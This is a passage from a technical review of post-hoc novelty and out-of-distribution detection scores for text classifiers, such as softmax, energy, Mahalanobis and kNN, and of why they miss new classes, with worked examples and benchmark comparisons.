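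Which system makes fewer mistakes depends on the share of queries that are out of scope. If the error rates stayed the same and 5% of 10,000 queries were out of scope, the language model would catch about 140 more of them than RoBERTa but get about 650 more ordinary requests wrong. If half were out of scope, it would catch 1,375 more but get 340 more ordinary requests wrong.

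## Scoring texts with a classifier that is already trained

A trained classifier produces an embedding and K logits for every text, and either can be used to compute a novelty score. The scores in this section don't change the model's weights, so a team can add them to a system already in use. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) call such methods "post-hoc" and consider them the best fit for businesses because they require no novel texts for training or changes to the model.

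In the table, z_i is the logit for class i, p_i is its softmax probability, h is the text's embedding, μ_c is the mean embedding of class c's training texts, and S is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their class means. For every score, a higher value indicates a more novel text.

| Score | Formula | What the team must store |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | −max p_i | Nothing |
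| The same with temperature T | −max softmax(z/T) | T |
| Entropy | −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) | Nothing |
| Maximum logit | −max z_i | Nothing |
| Energy | −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) | Nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | K means and one matrix |
| k nearest neighbours (kNN) | Distance from h to the k-th nearest training embedding | All training embeddings |

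### Scores from the softmax probabilities

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability as a novelty score, even though they knew it often misstated how likely the classifier was to be right. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. A threshold can still detect novel examples if they mostly score lower than known ones. If known texts mostly get 99% and novel ones mostly get 91%, a threshold of 95% separates most of them, even if the classifier isn't right 99% of the time.

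In practice, many texts get a top probability just below 100%. *Igeood* (2022) describes unscaled softmax outputs as "usually spiky", which makes them less suitable for detection. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Teams usually choose T using held-out texts from the known classes, so that the probabilities match how often the classifier is right. With logits of 2, 0 and 0, setting T to 2 lowers the top probability from 79% to 58%.

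Lowering every text's top probability doesn't help by itself, because detection depends on the order of the texts. Temperature can change that order when there are three or more classes, but not when there are two, because then the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits. For example, a text with logits of 1, 0 and −6 has a top probability of 73%, lower than the 79% of the text above. At T = 2, its top probability is 61%, higher than the other text's 58%. The order reverses because this text has one logit close to the highest, while the other text has two that are moderately far below it, and a higher temperature gives classes with moderately lower logits more weight.

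Entropy depends on all K probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log K, when all classes are equally likely. Suppose two texts both have a top probability of 50%. If the rest goes to a single other class, the entropy is 0.69, and the text probably lies between two known classes. If ten other classes get 5% each, the entropy is 1.84, and the text fits no known class well. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a closely related score, the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, and found that its results were highly correlated with those of the maximum softmax probability. For a two-class classifier, entropy and maximum softmax probability rank all texts in the same order.

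### Two texts with the same probabilities

All scores based on probabilities leave out the overall level of the logits. Here are two example texts for a classifier with three known classes.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 8 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| The same at T = 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 10 |
| Energy | −2.24 | −10.24 |

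For text A, the exponentials add up to 7.39 + 1 + 1 = 9.39, whose logarithm is 2.24. Each of text B's logits is 8 higher, so its energy is 8 lower.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy as a replacement for the softmax score and showed how the two are related:

log(maximum softmax probability) = energy + maximum logit

The sum of the energy and the maximum logit is −2.24 + 2 for text A and −10.24 + 10 for text B. Both come to −0.24, the logarithm of 0.79. Known examples tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between known and novel examples.

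Energy and maximum logit are close substitutes. Negative energy is never lower than the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most the natural log of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 5.0 for the 150 intents of CLINC150. The gap is widest when many classes have logits close to the maximum.

The level of the logits helps when texts from known classes have higher logits than novel texts. Suppose text A is a recipe, with few words that raise any logit, and text B is a news story about a government's technology budget. Energy correctly ranks the recipe as more novel, while maximum softmax probability gives both texts the same score. But if text A is a two-line story from a known class and text B is an early COVID-19 article full of words from politics, economy and technology, energy wrongly ranks the two-line story as more novel, which is worse than a tie.

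The training loss doesn't guarantee that known texts have lower energy, although Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes their energy down and so aligns energy with how probable an input is. Raising all of a text's logits equally lowers its energy without changing the loss. If known texts do end up with lower energy, it is because of how the network computes its logits. For instance, familiar wording may activate its features more strongly.

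Liu and colleagues tested energy on images. With a classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, energy reduced the average FPR95 over six unrelated image collections from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six collections.

### Distances to the training texts

Distance scores compare a new text's embedding with those of the training texts. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the embedding is from the nearest class mean, scaled by how much the training texts vary in each direction. For example, suppose a class's embeddings have two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A text 2 units from the mean along the first dimension has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, which is ordinary for the class. If the same 2 units were along the second dimension, the squared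 distance would be (2/0.5)² = 16, and the text probably wouldn't belong to the class.

This score assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its mean and that all the clouds have roughly the same shape. The shared shape is partly necessary because a single class can have too few texts to estimate its own covariance matrix. In CLINC150, for example, each intent has only 100 training queries. Embeddings from the base version of BERT have 768 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a matrix estimated from 100 queries cannot be inverted. Pooling the queries of all intents makes the estimate possible.

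Treating a class as a single cloud can be a problem when its texts form separate groups. If a sport class contains football reports and chess columns, its mean may fall between the two groups, where there are no training texts. A novel text that lands there gets a low Mahalanobis distance although nothing in the training data resembles it.

The kNN score avoids this because it uses individual training texts instead of means, but the team has to choose k. With k = 1, one odd or mislabelled training text can make every new text near it look familiar. If k is larger than the number of training texts in a class, the k-th neighbour of every text in that class belongs to another class, so the whole class looks more novel than it should.

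The local outlier factor, a related method, divides the typical density of training texts around a text's neighbours by the density around the text itself. A factor well above 1 means that the text lies in a much sparser region than its neighbours do. Costache and colleagues present outlier factors as a way to avoid setting an arbitrary confidence threshold, but someone still has to choose a cutoff above 1.

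Distance scores need more memory and computation than the others, but not prohibitively more. Baran and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on 66,223 news headlines. Storing a 768-number embedding of each headline takes about 200 megabytes, and comparing a new headline with all of them takes about 51 million multiplications. The Mahalanobis distance takes under a million. Running the encoder on a ten-word headline takes about a billion multiplications, so neither score would slow the system down much.

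### Results on text from 2016 to 2023

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability on text by withholding classes from three collections of messages and news stories. Their classifiers were small networks without pre-training.

| Collection | Known classes | Withheld classes | AUROC | Average top probability, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 15 | 5 | 75% | 65% |
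| Reuters, 8 subjects | 6 | 2 | 92% | 72% |
| Reuters, 52 subjects | 40 | 12 | 95% | 47% |

The score worked much better on the Reuters stories than on 20 Newsgroups. On messages from the withheld newsgroups, the classifier's top probability averaged 65%, higher than the 53% it averaged on messages from known newsgroups that it labelled wrongly. With 15 known classes, the top probability could have been as low as 7%.

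Pre-training changed how well the same score works. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. They tested the classifiers on texts from five unrelated sources, including newsgroup messages and image captions, and measured FPR95 with the unrelated texts as the positive class. A random score would get 95%. Older models, such as averaged word vectors and recurrent networks, were often close to 95%, and reached approximately 100% on newsgroup messages. They gave higher confidence scores to messages about motorcycles and computer hardware than to the film reviews they had been trained on.

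BERT, RoBERTa and the other pre-trained models always did better than chance at telling known texts from unrelated ones, but RoBERTa's confidence scores for the two groups still overlapped. Hendrycks and colleagues caution against attributing the improvement to the amount of pre-training data. BERT was pre-trained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, which supplied some of the older models' word vectors, was trained on 840 billion.

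Models without pre-training can still do well on some datasets. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 95% with averaged word vectors when the known texts were full-length IMDB reviews and the others were product reviews. Results can therefore depend as much on the datasets as on the model.

Researchers returned to distance scores once better embeddings were available. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to the embeddings of pre-trained models to recognise unsupported user requests (*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, 2021).

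Baran and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of scores for trained text classifiers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven sets of known texts, five times each, and compared eight scores over 20 pairings of known and other texts. They did not include Mahalanobis distance or maximum logit. Here are the AUROC values for four scores on six of the pairings. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the logits with information from the embedding.

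| Known texts | Other texts | Softmax | Energy | kNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven HuffPost topics | Ten other HuffPost topics | 74.2% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 79.9% |
| Seven HuffPost topics | Twitter posts | 74.8% | 84.8% | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| Seven HuffPost topics | IMDB reviews | 96.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroups on politics | Newsgroups on sport | 91.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
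| IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | 76.0% | 74.9% | 97.5% | 98.4% |
| SST-2 sentences | IMDB reviews | 83.2% | 82.7% | 87.2% | 83.9% |

The kNN score had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax probability in all 20 pairings and a lower FPR95 in 19 of them. The exception was the last row, where its FPR95 averaged 88%, against 78% for softmax, and varied widely between training runs.

The size of kNN's lead depends on how the two sets of texts differ. kNN led by 6 points on new topics from the same news site, the task closest to novelty detection in the strict sense. It led by 18 points on Twitter posts, which resemble the news site's texts in topic but not in style, and by more than 21 on Yelp reviews. The Yelp reviews still fit the classifier's two classes, positive and negative, so most of kNN's detections there would be false alarms for a team looking for new classes, though useful to one that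 wants a warning about any change in its data.

Energy scored higher than maximum softmax probability in all six pairings of newsgroup subjects, by 1 to 5 points, and slightly lower in all six pairings of review collections, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Baran and colleagues conclude that energy helps with new classes but not with a change of domain. The number of classes could also explain the results, because every review classifier had two classes and the newsgroup classifiers had four or five.

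With two classes, the energy score and the top softmax probability should rank texts in nearly the same order. Each training step moves the output weights of the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, so if the weights start out small, the two logits end up close to a and −a. The energy is then close to −log(exp(a) + exp(−a)), which, like the top probability, depends only on the size of a. This fits the small differences that Baran and colleagues measured. A test with a change of domain and more than two classes would show which explanation is right.

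Two of the more elaborate scores had a lower AUROC than maximum softmax probability in all 20 pairings: DICE, which removes some of the output layer's weights, and KL-matching, which compares a text's probabilities with the average for each class. Baran and colleagues took every score's settings from its original paper instead of tuning them for text, so some of the weaker scores could probably do better with tuning.

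One pairing used nonsense texts made by randomly mixing words from headlines on the known topics. A person would reject these at once, but the best scoring method, kNN, reached an AUROC of only 67.6%. Baran and colleagues infer that the fine-tuned model still behaves much like a bag-of-words model, whose output depends on which words occur but not on their order.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

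More recent work uses the embedding instead of the output layer. In *NLP-ADBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 19 methods on eight datasets, each with one class withheld as novel. They did not train a classifier on the known classes, so the comparison excludes softmax and energy. Sixteen methods apply a general outlier detector to embeddings, either from BERT or from text-embedding-3-large, a larger commercial model by OpenAI. The other three work directly on text. The AUROC values below are for three of the detectors on four of the datasets. LUNAR is a neural network that learns from the distances between a text and its neighbours, and DATE is a transformer trained to detect replaced words.

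| Withheld class | BERT with LUNAR | OpenAI with local outlier factor | OpenAI with LUNAR | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World news in AG News | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Entertainment in BBC News | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Negative reviews on IMDB | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Spam among text messages | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

LUNAR with OpenAI embeddings came first on five of the eight datasets, including all three news collections. It did poorly on spam messages, which contain telltale strings such as phone numbers and odd abbreviations. DATE, which detects unusual words, did much better there. The best method on IMDB, which checks each dimension separately for extreme values, had an AUROC of 0.74.

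The choice of embedding often mattered more than the choice between the two neighbour-based detectors, LUNAR and the local outlier factor. On AG News, replacing BERT's embeddings with OpenAI's raised LUNAR's AUROC by 15 points, while LUNAR beat the local outlier factor by only 3 points on the same OpenAI embeddings. But DeepSVDD, which fits a sphere around the known texts, did worse than chance on AG News even with the OpenAI embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.47. The larger embeddings were also slower, taking 0.38 seconds per text with LUNAR, compared to 0.08 seconds for BERT's.

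Li and colleagues also rank the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, and the order changes a good deal, but some of those figures cannot be right. On Yelp, where novel reviews make up about 17% of the test, they report an AUROC of 0.60 and a precision-recall area of 0.86 for the detector that looks for extreme values. The best ranking consistent with an AUROC of 0.60 puts 60% of the novel reviews first and the other 40% last, and its precision-recall area is about 0.65. Several other pairs of values for Yelp and for a dataset of emotions have the same problem, so the changes in rank on those two datasets are not good evidence that the two measures rank the methods differently.

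The April 2026 study by Erlygin and Zaytsev starts from a different distance score. The system compares a text's embedding with the centre of each known class and accepts the text if the highest cosine similarity, μ_cᵀh for vectors of length 1, reaches a threshold τ. The study measures how well uncertainty scores detect all kinds of errors, so its results are only weak evidence of how well a score separates novel texts from known ones. It does not include softmax or energy scores.

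Erlygin and Zaytsev test the distance between that similarity and τ, the ambiguity of the text alone, and their combined score, HolUE. On CLINC150, how the three compare depends on the threshold. The first row of the table uses the strict threshold discussed earlier, and the scores again run from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect).

| Out-of-scope queries accepted | Distance to threshold | Ambiguity alone | HolUE |
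|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

With a strict threshold, ambiguity predicts mistakes much better than distance to the threshold does. With a looser one, distance predicts them better, and HolUE's lead over distance shrinks to 0.01. Erlygin and Zaytsev write that HolUE outperforms all the baselines across all datasets and thresholds, but in their results for AG News, it scores 0.41 against 0.42 for distance when the system accepts 20% of the novel texts. HolUE also includes a small network trained to recognise errors, so a team would need labelled examples of mistakes, including accepted novel texts, to use it.

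### Which rankings carry over to other datasets

The most consistent result is that neighbour-based scores do better on new topics, both with RoBERTa fine-tuned on known classes and with general embeddings trained without the class labels. But only Baran and colleagues compared such a score directly with softmax, and they used one model, so the size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. More than one study also found that better pre-training helps, whether the score comes from the output layer or the embedding.

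The order of the leading methods is much less stable. ViM beat kNN on all six pairings of newsgroup subjects, kNN beat ViM on all eight tests of the HuffPost classifier, and each won three tests on reviews. ViM could also do worse than the softmax baseline. When the classifier had trained on headlines of about ten words and the other texts were IMDB reviews of about 230 words, ViM's FPR95 was 87%, compared to 20% for softmax. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM is sensitive to long texts when the training texts were short. A news site that adds full articles to a feed of headlines might have this problem.

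A published ranking of detectors may therefore not hold for texts of a different length or for a different number of known classes, since energy helps little when there are only two. It also matters whether the novel class differs in topic or in particular words, since the best detector for news did badly on spam.

### The case for keeping the softmax baseline

Maximum softmax probability takes one line of code and requires no stored training data, which can matter if the training texts are confidential. Methods proposed to replace it have not consistently beaten it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* called it "nontrivial to surpass" in 2021, and it ranked first among the detection methods in Varshney and colleagues' review-author task.

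A low top probability can also identify misclassified texts from known classes. On the 15 known newsgroups, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top probability to separate correctly from incorrectly classified messages with an AUROC of 89%, compared with 75% for detecting messages from withheld groups. A message halfway between two overlapping newsgroups can have many close neighbours in the training data, so a kNN score would not flag it, but its low top probability would.

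The softmax baseline is still weak in absolute terms. On new HuffPost topics, its FPR95 was 82%, and the best of the other seven scores only reduced this to 72%, so new topics similar to the known ones remained hard to detect.

Since all these scores come from the same run of the classifier, a team can compare softmax, energy and kNN on a few withheld classes. Storing the training embeddings for kNN is worthwhile if it performs clearly better than the others. If its lead is only a point or two and changes with the choice of withheld classes, softmax is easier to maintain.

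## Why these scores miss new classes

The best score in Baran and colleagues' comparison reached an AUROC of only about 80% on new HuffPost topics. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such failures. Some failures could be fixed by using another score, some would require another encoder, and some are due to a flawed test.

### Confidence far from the training texts

Cross-entropy is computed only on the training texts, so it does not penalise high confidence in parts of the embedding space that contain none of them, and a linear output layer is often very confident there. Suppose a classifier has two known classes and their logits for a text differ by 2, which gives a top probability of 88%. Doubling every number in the text's embedding raises the difference to 4 (ignoring the layer's constant terms) and the top probability to 98%. Multiplying every number by five raises the top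 probability to 99.995%. A novel text can therefore get a more confident label than a typical known text just because the numbers in its embedding are larger. Encoders such as BERT normalise the scale of their embeddings, which limits this effect, but a novel text can still lie further from the boundary between known classes than most known texts do.

Scheirer and colleagues expressed this problem as a formula in 2013. The open space O is the region far from all training examples. If f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns a known class and 0 where it rejects, the open-space risk is

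R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where S is a large ball containing both the training examples and the open space. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. As Costache and colleagues describe it, Scheirer and colleagues add this to the empirical risk, the error on the training data, and call the total the open-set risk.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and all the politics training texts lie within a circle of radius 1. The classifier labels half of a surrounding circle of radius 10 as politics. That half has an area of 50π, and the training texts occupy π of it, so the open-space risk is 98%. If the classifier rejected everything more than 2 units from the centre of the politics texts, the accepted area would be 4π and the risk 75%.

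The formula is better for explaining the problem than for measuring it. In 768 dimensions, a boundary with a radius only 1% too large encloses about 2,000 times the necessary volume, so even this very tight boundary has a risk of 99.95%. Volume also doesn't show where novel texts will land, and Costache and colleagues call the open-space risk unmeasurable. Methods that reduce this risk during training need a substitute for novel texts, which aren't available yet. For example, *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mixes the embeddings of different known classes to create artificial novel examples.

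Image classifiers can be confidently wrong about new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. The researchers also tested 14 larger models on three collections of novel images. With a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the models accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel ones as known.

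A practitioner can recognise this cause by looking at missed texts whose top probability is close to 100%. A distance score such as kNN should catch those whose embeddings are far from every training text. If the embeddings are close to those of known texts, the problem is the embedding, and changing the score may not help.

### What training leaves in the embedding

A classifier only has to learn features that separate its known classes. One trained to tell politics from sport can ignore most words about illness, even though those words would distinguish COVID-19 articles from both.

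Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that could tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. Its training never required it to tell cats from dogs, and its embeddings of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Researchers estimated how much of the failure no score could fix by training a linear classifier on the embeddings of both known and novel images, then testing it on other images from the same sets. They treated the remaining error as irreducible. On novel classes similar to the known ones, it was still over 5% for the largest model they tried. This limit is only approximate, because a score such as kNN can pick up patterns that no linear boundary captures.

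In other cases the embedding contains the information needed, but the score does not use it. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in the embedding that worked best for a particular novel dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The best directions for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

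In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, for example, Balachandran (2026) removed the Mac hardware messages from 20 Newsgroups and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the remaining known groups. The better of Mahalanobis distance and kNN detected the Mac messages with an AUROC of 0.57, while a linear classifier trained on labelled Mac messages reached 0.91 on the same embeddings. Fine-tuning had therefore kept most of the difference between the Mac messages and the known groups, but a detector couldn't identify the directions that separate them without Mac messages to learn from.

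Fine-tuning can also remove useful distinctions that the pre-trained model had. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. It measured the share of novel texts accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of the known texts.

| Known texts | Novel texts | kNN, pre-trained | kNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, pre-trained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
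|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE sentence pairs | 0% | 41% | 0% | 29% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB reviews | 2% | 29% | 1% | 21% |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | 21% | 74% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Some HuffPost topics | Other HuffPost topics | 85% | 47% | 94% | 47% |

Fine-tuning made detection much worse in the first three rows, where the novel texts come from another dataset, but much better in the last row, where they are new topics from the same site. In this test, the claim that fine-tuning destroys the features needed for detection is therefore right about new domains but wrong about new classes.

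The geometry of the embeddings explains both results. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa put all the newsgroup messages in one tight cluster, with the class means 1.5 degrees apart on average. Texts from other datasets formed separate clusters, so they were easy to detect. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the average angle between class means was 91 degrees, and accuracy on the known groups had risen from 5% to 79%. Texts from other datasets now landed between the newsgroup clusters, closer to the known texts than before. The HuffPost topics, by contrast, started in the same cluster, and only fine-tuning separated them.

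In the HuffPost test, two of the three training methods have identical figures on every measure, which suggests that somebody copied a row by mistake. The third method gave similar results (51% for kNN), so the direction of the effect is probably right.

The pre-trained model's poor result may also be specific to RoBERTa, which is not pre-trained to place texts on the same topic close together. In *NLP-ADBench*, OpenAI's embeddings worked well on withheld news topics without any training on the known classes.

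A team can separate these possibilities by withholding a class, training a linear classifier to tell half of that class's texts from known texts, and testing it on the other half. If the linear classifier succeeds where kNN fails, the embedding contains the information needed to detect the class, but the kNN score doesn't capture it. If both fail, the team should try another encoder. The linear classifier is only a diagnostic, because it needs labelled examples of the class it detects.

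### Difficult texts mistaken for novel ones

A low top probability means that the classifier has split the probability among several known classes. An article about the government's budget might get 50% for politics and 48% for economy, although it clearly fits the existing classes. An article about COVID-19, a new topic, might get 95% for politics because it is full of ministers' names.

The central argument of Li and colleagues is that these scores measure the wrong quantities. Novelty detection requires the probability that a text comes from a different distribution, but scores based on logits measure uncertainty about the label, and distance scores measure how unusual an embedding is. Li and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for finding new ones, whatever score a team computes from it.

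They tested label uncertainty with photographs that human annotators had given several correct labels, such as a picture showing two objects. The models were less certain about these photographs than about other known images. When all the known images in the test were of this kind, the AUROC for detecting similar novel classes was only about 0.6. Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup results, described earlier, show the same problem in text. On average, their classifier was less confident about known messages that it mislabelled than about messages from withheld groups, so a threshold would have rejected many difficult known messages before most of the novel ones.

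Ambiguous texts can outnumber novel ones. If 5% of 10,000 texts are novel and 8% of the rest are ambiguous, there are 500 novel texts and 760 ambiguous ones. If a score ranks both groups alike, about 60% of the texts it flags as novel would be ambiguous, even if it made no other mistakes.

Better estimates of uncertainty do not necessarily help. Bayesian methods distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous text from uncertainty caused by too little training data. A detector could use the second kind as a sign of a new class, but Li and colleagues point out that it shrinks as a team collects more examples of the known classes. With unlimited examples it would vanish, although new classes would still exist. In their experiment with three known image classes, detection got worse as the training data grew.

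They tested the argument on text only once, with a model trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. At a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of the MNLI pairs, the model also accepted 96% of pairs from SNLI and 83% of pairs from QNLI, a dataset built from questions about Wikipedia. (Their main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which does not match their table.) Only the QNLI result is evidence about new classes, because SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI. High confidence on SNLI may also be justified, since Arora and colleagues measured 80% accuracy on it for a different model trained on MNLI in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*.

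Balachandran largely accepts the argument but adds that some apparent failures come from errors in building the test, which a tester can correct. Uncertainty can also be useful even as an imperfect stand-in for novelty, and Li and colleagues themselves note that softmax often matches the best methods on demanding image benchmarks. Still, a good score on one dataset does not guarantee a good score on the next, because the link between uncertainty and novelty depends on how many known texts are ambiguous.

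A team can check for this cause by examining the known texts that the system rejects. If most have two high probabilities instead of many small ones, the score is probably measuring ambiguity. The team can then recompute the AUROC with only ambiguous texts as the known examples. A large drop confirms that the score does not reliably separate difficult texts from new ones.

### New classes and new domains

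Softmax confidence misses some unfamiliar texts because it isn't affected by features unrelated to the label. Suppose the word "beautifully" is four times as common in positive film reviews as in negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive and nothing else in a review containing the word favors either class, the probability that the review is positive is 80%. Replacing "movie" with "book" doesn't change this probability if each word is as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, because the likelihoods of both classes change by the same factor, which cancels.

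A language model trained on the known texts does respond to the change, because it predicts each word from those before it and "book" is less likely than "movie" in film reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so unfamiliar wording raises it whether or not that wording affects the label.

Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches using models of about the same size, RoBERTa for softmax confidence and GPT-2 for perplexity, both fine-tuned on the known texts. They expected confidence to work better for semantic shift, where new classes appear, and perplexity to work better for background shift, where only the setting changes. Here are the AUROC values for some of their 14 dataset pairs.

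| Known texts | Other texts | Main shift | Softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five HuffPost topics | 36 other HuffPost topics | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Four DBpedia classes | Ten other DBpedia classes | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SST-2 sentences | IMDB reviews | Background | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| SST-2 sentences | Yelp reviews | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Background | 67.1% | 77.9% |
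| MNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 76.5% | 68.0% |

Softmax did better on both tests with new classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 tests with a background shift. The exception is the last row, which isn't a pure background shift because RTE has two labels and MNLI has three. Only two tests support the conclusion about new classes, but their gaps of 13 and 19 points are large.

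The classifier labelled most of the Yelp reviews correctly, so its high confidence was appropriate despite softmax's low score of 57.5%. A team that wants a warning about every change in its data would find perplexity far more useful than softmax.

Arora and colleagues also varied the size of each shift. Perplexity detected the change better as they increased the unrelated text added to SST-2 sentences from 25 to 200 words, and softmax improved as they moved more HuffPost topics from the known classes to the novel ones. A larger RoBERTa was much better at detecting the change from IMDB to Yelp, perhaps because its embedding contains more background features, but hardly any better at detecting new HuffPost topics.

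The best possible score for new topics may not be far above these figures. As a rough estimate of the upper limit, Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on labelled examples of both known and novel HuffPost texts. It reached 72.0%, which can't be a true limit because softmax scored higher without seeing any novel texts, but the result suggests that word counts alone separate these topics poorly. On DBpedia the same method reached 99.6%, so softmax left considerable room for improvement there.

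Perplexity can also make repetitive texts look more familiar than the known ones, because language models assign high probability to repetition. On MNLI pairs with the phrase "and true is true" added five times, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Form letters or repetitive spam might cause the same problem.

If the system rejects many texts after a new source is added, somebody should label a sample by hand. If the known labels still fit and the classifier usually gets them right, the shift is in the background and no new class is needed.

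### What learning theory rules out

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that in several scenarios no algorithm can learn to detect novel classes, as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory defines learning. In that theory, a problem is learnable if an algorithm can come close to the best achievable result, with high probability, given enough training examples. The proofs use a condition, derived in the paper, that must hold for detection to be learnable. The paper continues work that began with *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

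More training data does not always help. Suppose a detector uses a single feature, whether a text mentions money. Half the known texts mention money, and half the incoming texts are novel. The novel texts might all mention money, or none of them might.

| Rule | Errors if all novel texts mention money | Errors if none do |
|---|---|---|
| Reject texts that mention money | 25% | 75% |
| Reject texts that don't | 75% | 25% |
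| Reject everything | 50% | 50% |
| Accept everything | 50% | 50% |

The known texts are the same in both futures, so even a million of them wouldn't help us choose a rule. For each future, some rule has an error rate of 25%, but every rule averages 50% over the two. This happens because known and novel texts share the only feature the detector can use. If it could also use the word "coronavirus", and no known text contained that word, it could reject texts with the word without rejecting any known ones.

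The impossibility theorems concern guarantees over whole families of possible new classes. They don't give an error rate for any real dataset, and they don't rule out a detector that works well on the new classes likely to appear on a news site. Fang and colleagues say some of the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for several existing methods.

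Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the earlier results are too pessimistic. Uniform learnability requires one number of training examples to be enough for every problem in the family. Non-uniform learnability lets that number differ between problems, and under this weaker requirement several of the negative results become positive. The weaker requirement would not help in the money example, where no number of known texts is enough. There, the detector needs another feature or some knowledge of what the novel texts will be like.

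### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze and colleagues found in 2022 that image classifiers with better accuracy on their known classes also tend to be better at detecting new ones. If this held for text, ordinary improvements to a classifier would also improve its novelty detection.

Li and colleagues looked for a similar link in 54 image models with 1,000 known classes. Among the weaker models, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose almost linearly with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, models with similar accuracy differed much more in how well they detected new classes, and the pre-training data had a larger influence. Some of the best detectors had been pre-trained on a collection that included the supposedly new classes.

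The pre-training data of a recent text encoder probably cover most topics that a tester might withhold, so the test may overstate how well the encoder handles a truly new topic. COVID-19 is an example of a truly new topic for BERT, which was released in 2018, before the disease appeared.

In text, evidence on the link between accuracy on known classes and detection of new ones is indirect and mixed. Uppaal and colleagues measured both during fine-tuning. On new HuffPost topics, both improved. With newsgroup messages as the known texts and RTE sentence pairs as the novel ones, accuracy rose but distance scores became worse at detecting the novel texts. For one training method, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten. Among the systems that Larson and colleagues trained with 250 out-of-scope queries, Rasa was less accurate than BERT on known intents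 but caught more of the out-of-scope queries.

A proper test would compare many text classifiers on the same withheld classes using a measure such as AUROC, and none of these does that. For now, improving accuracy seems a reasonable first step when the expected new classes resemble the known ones, but it's a poor way to prepare for texts from another domain.

### Errors in the test

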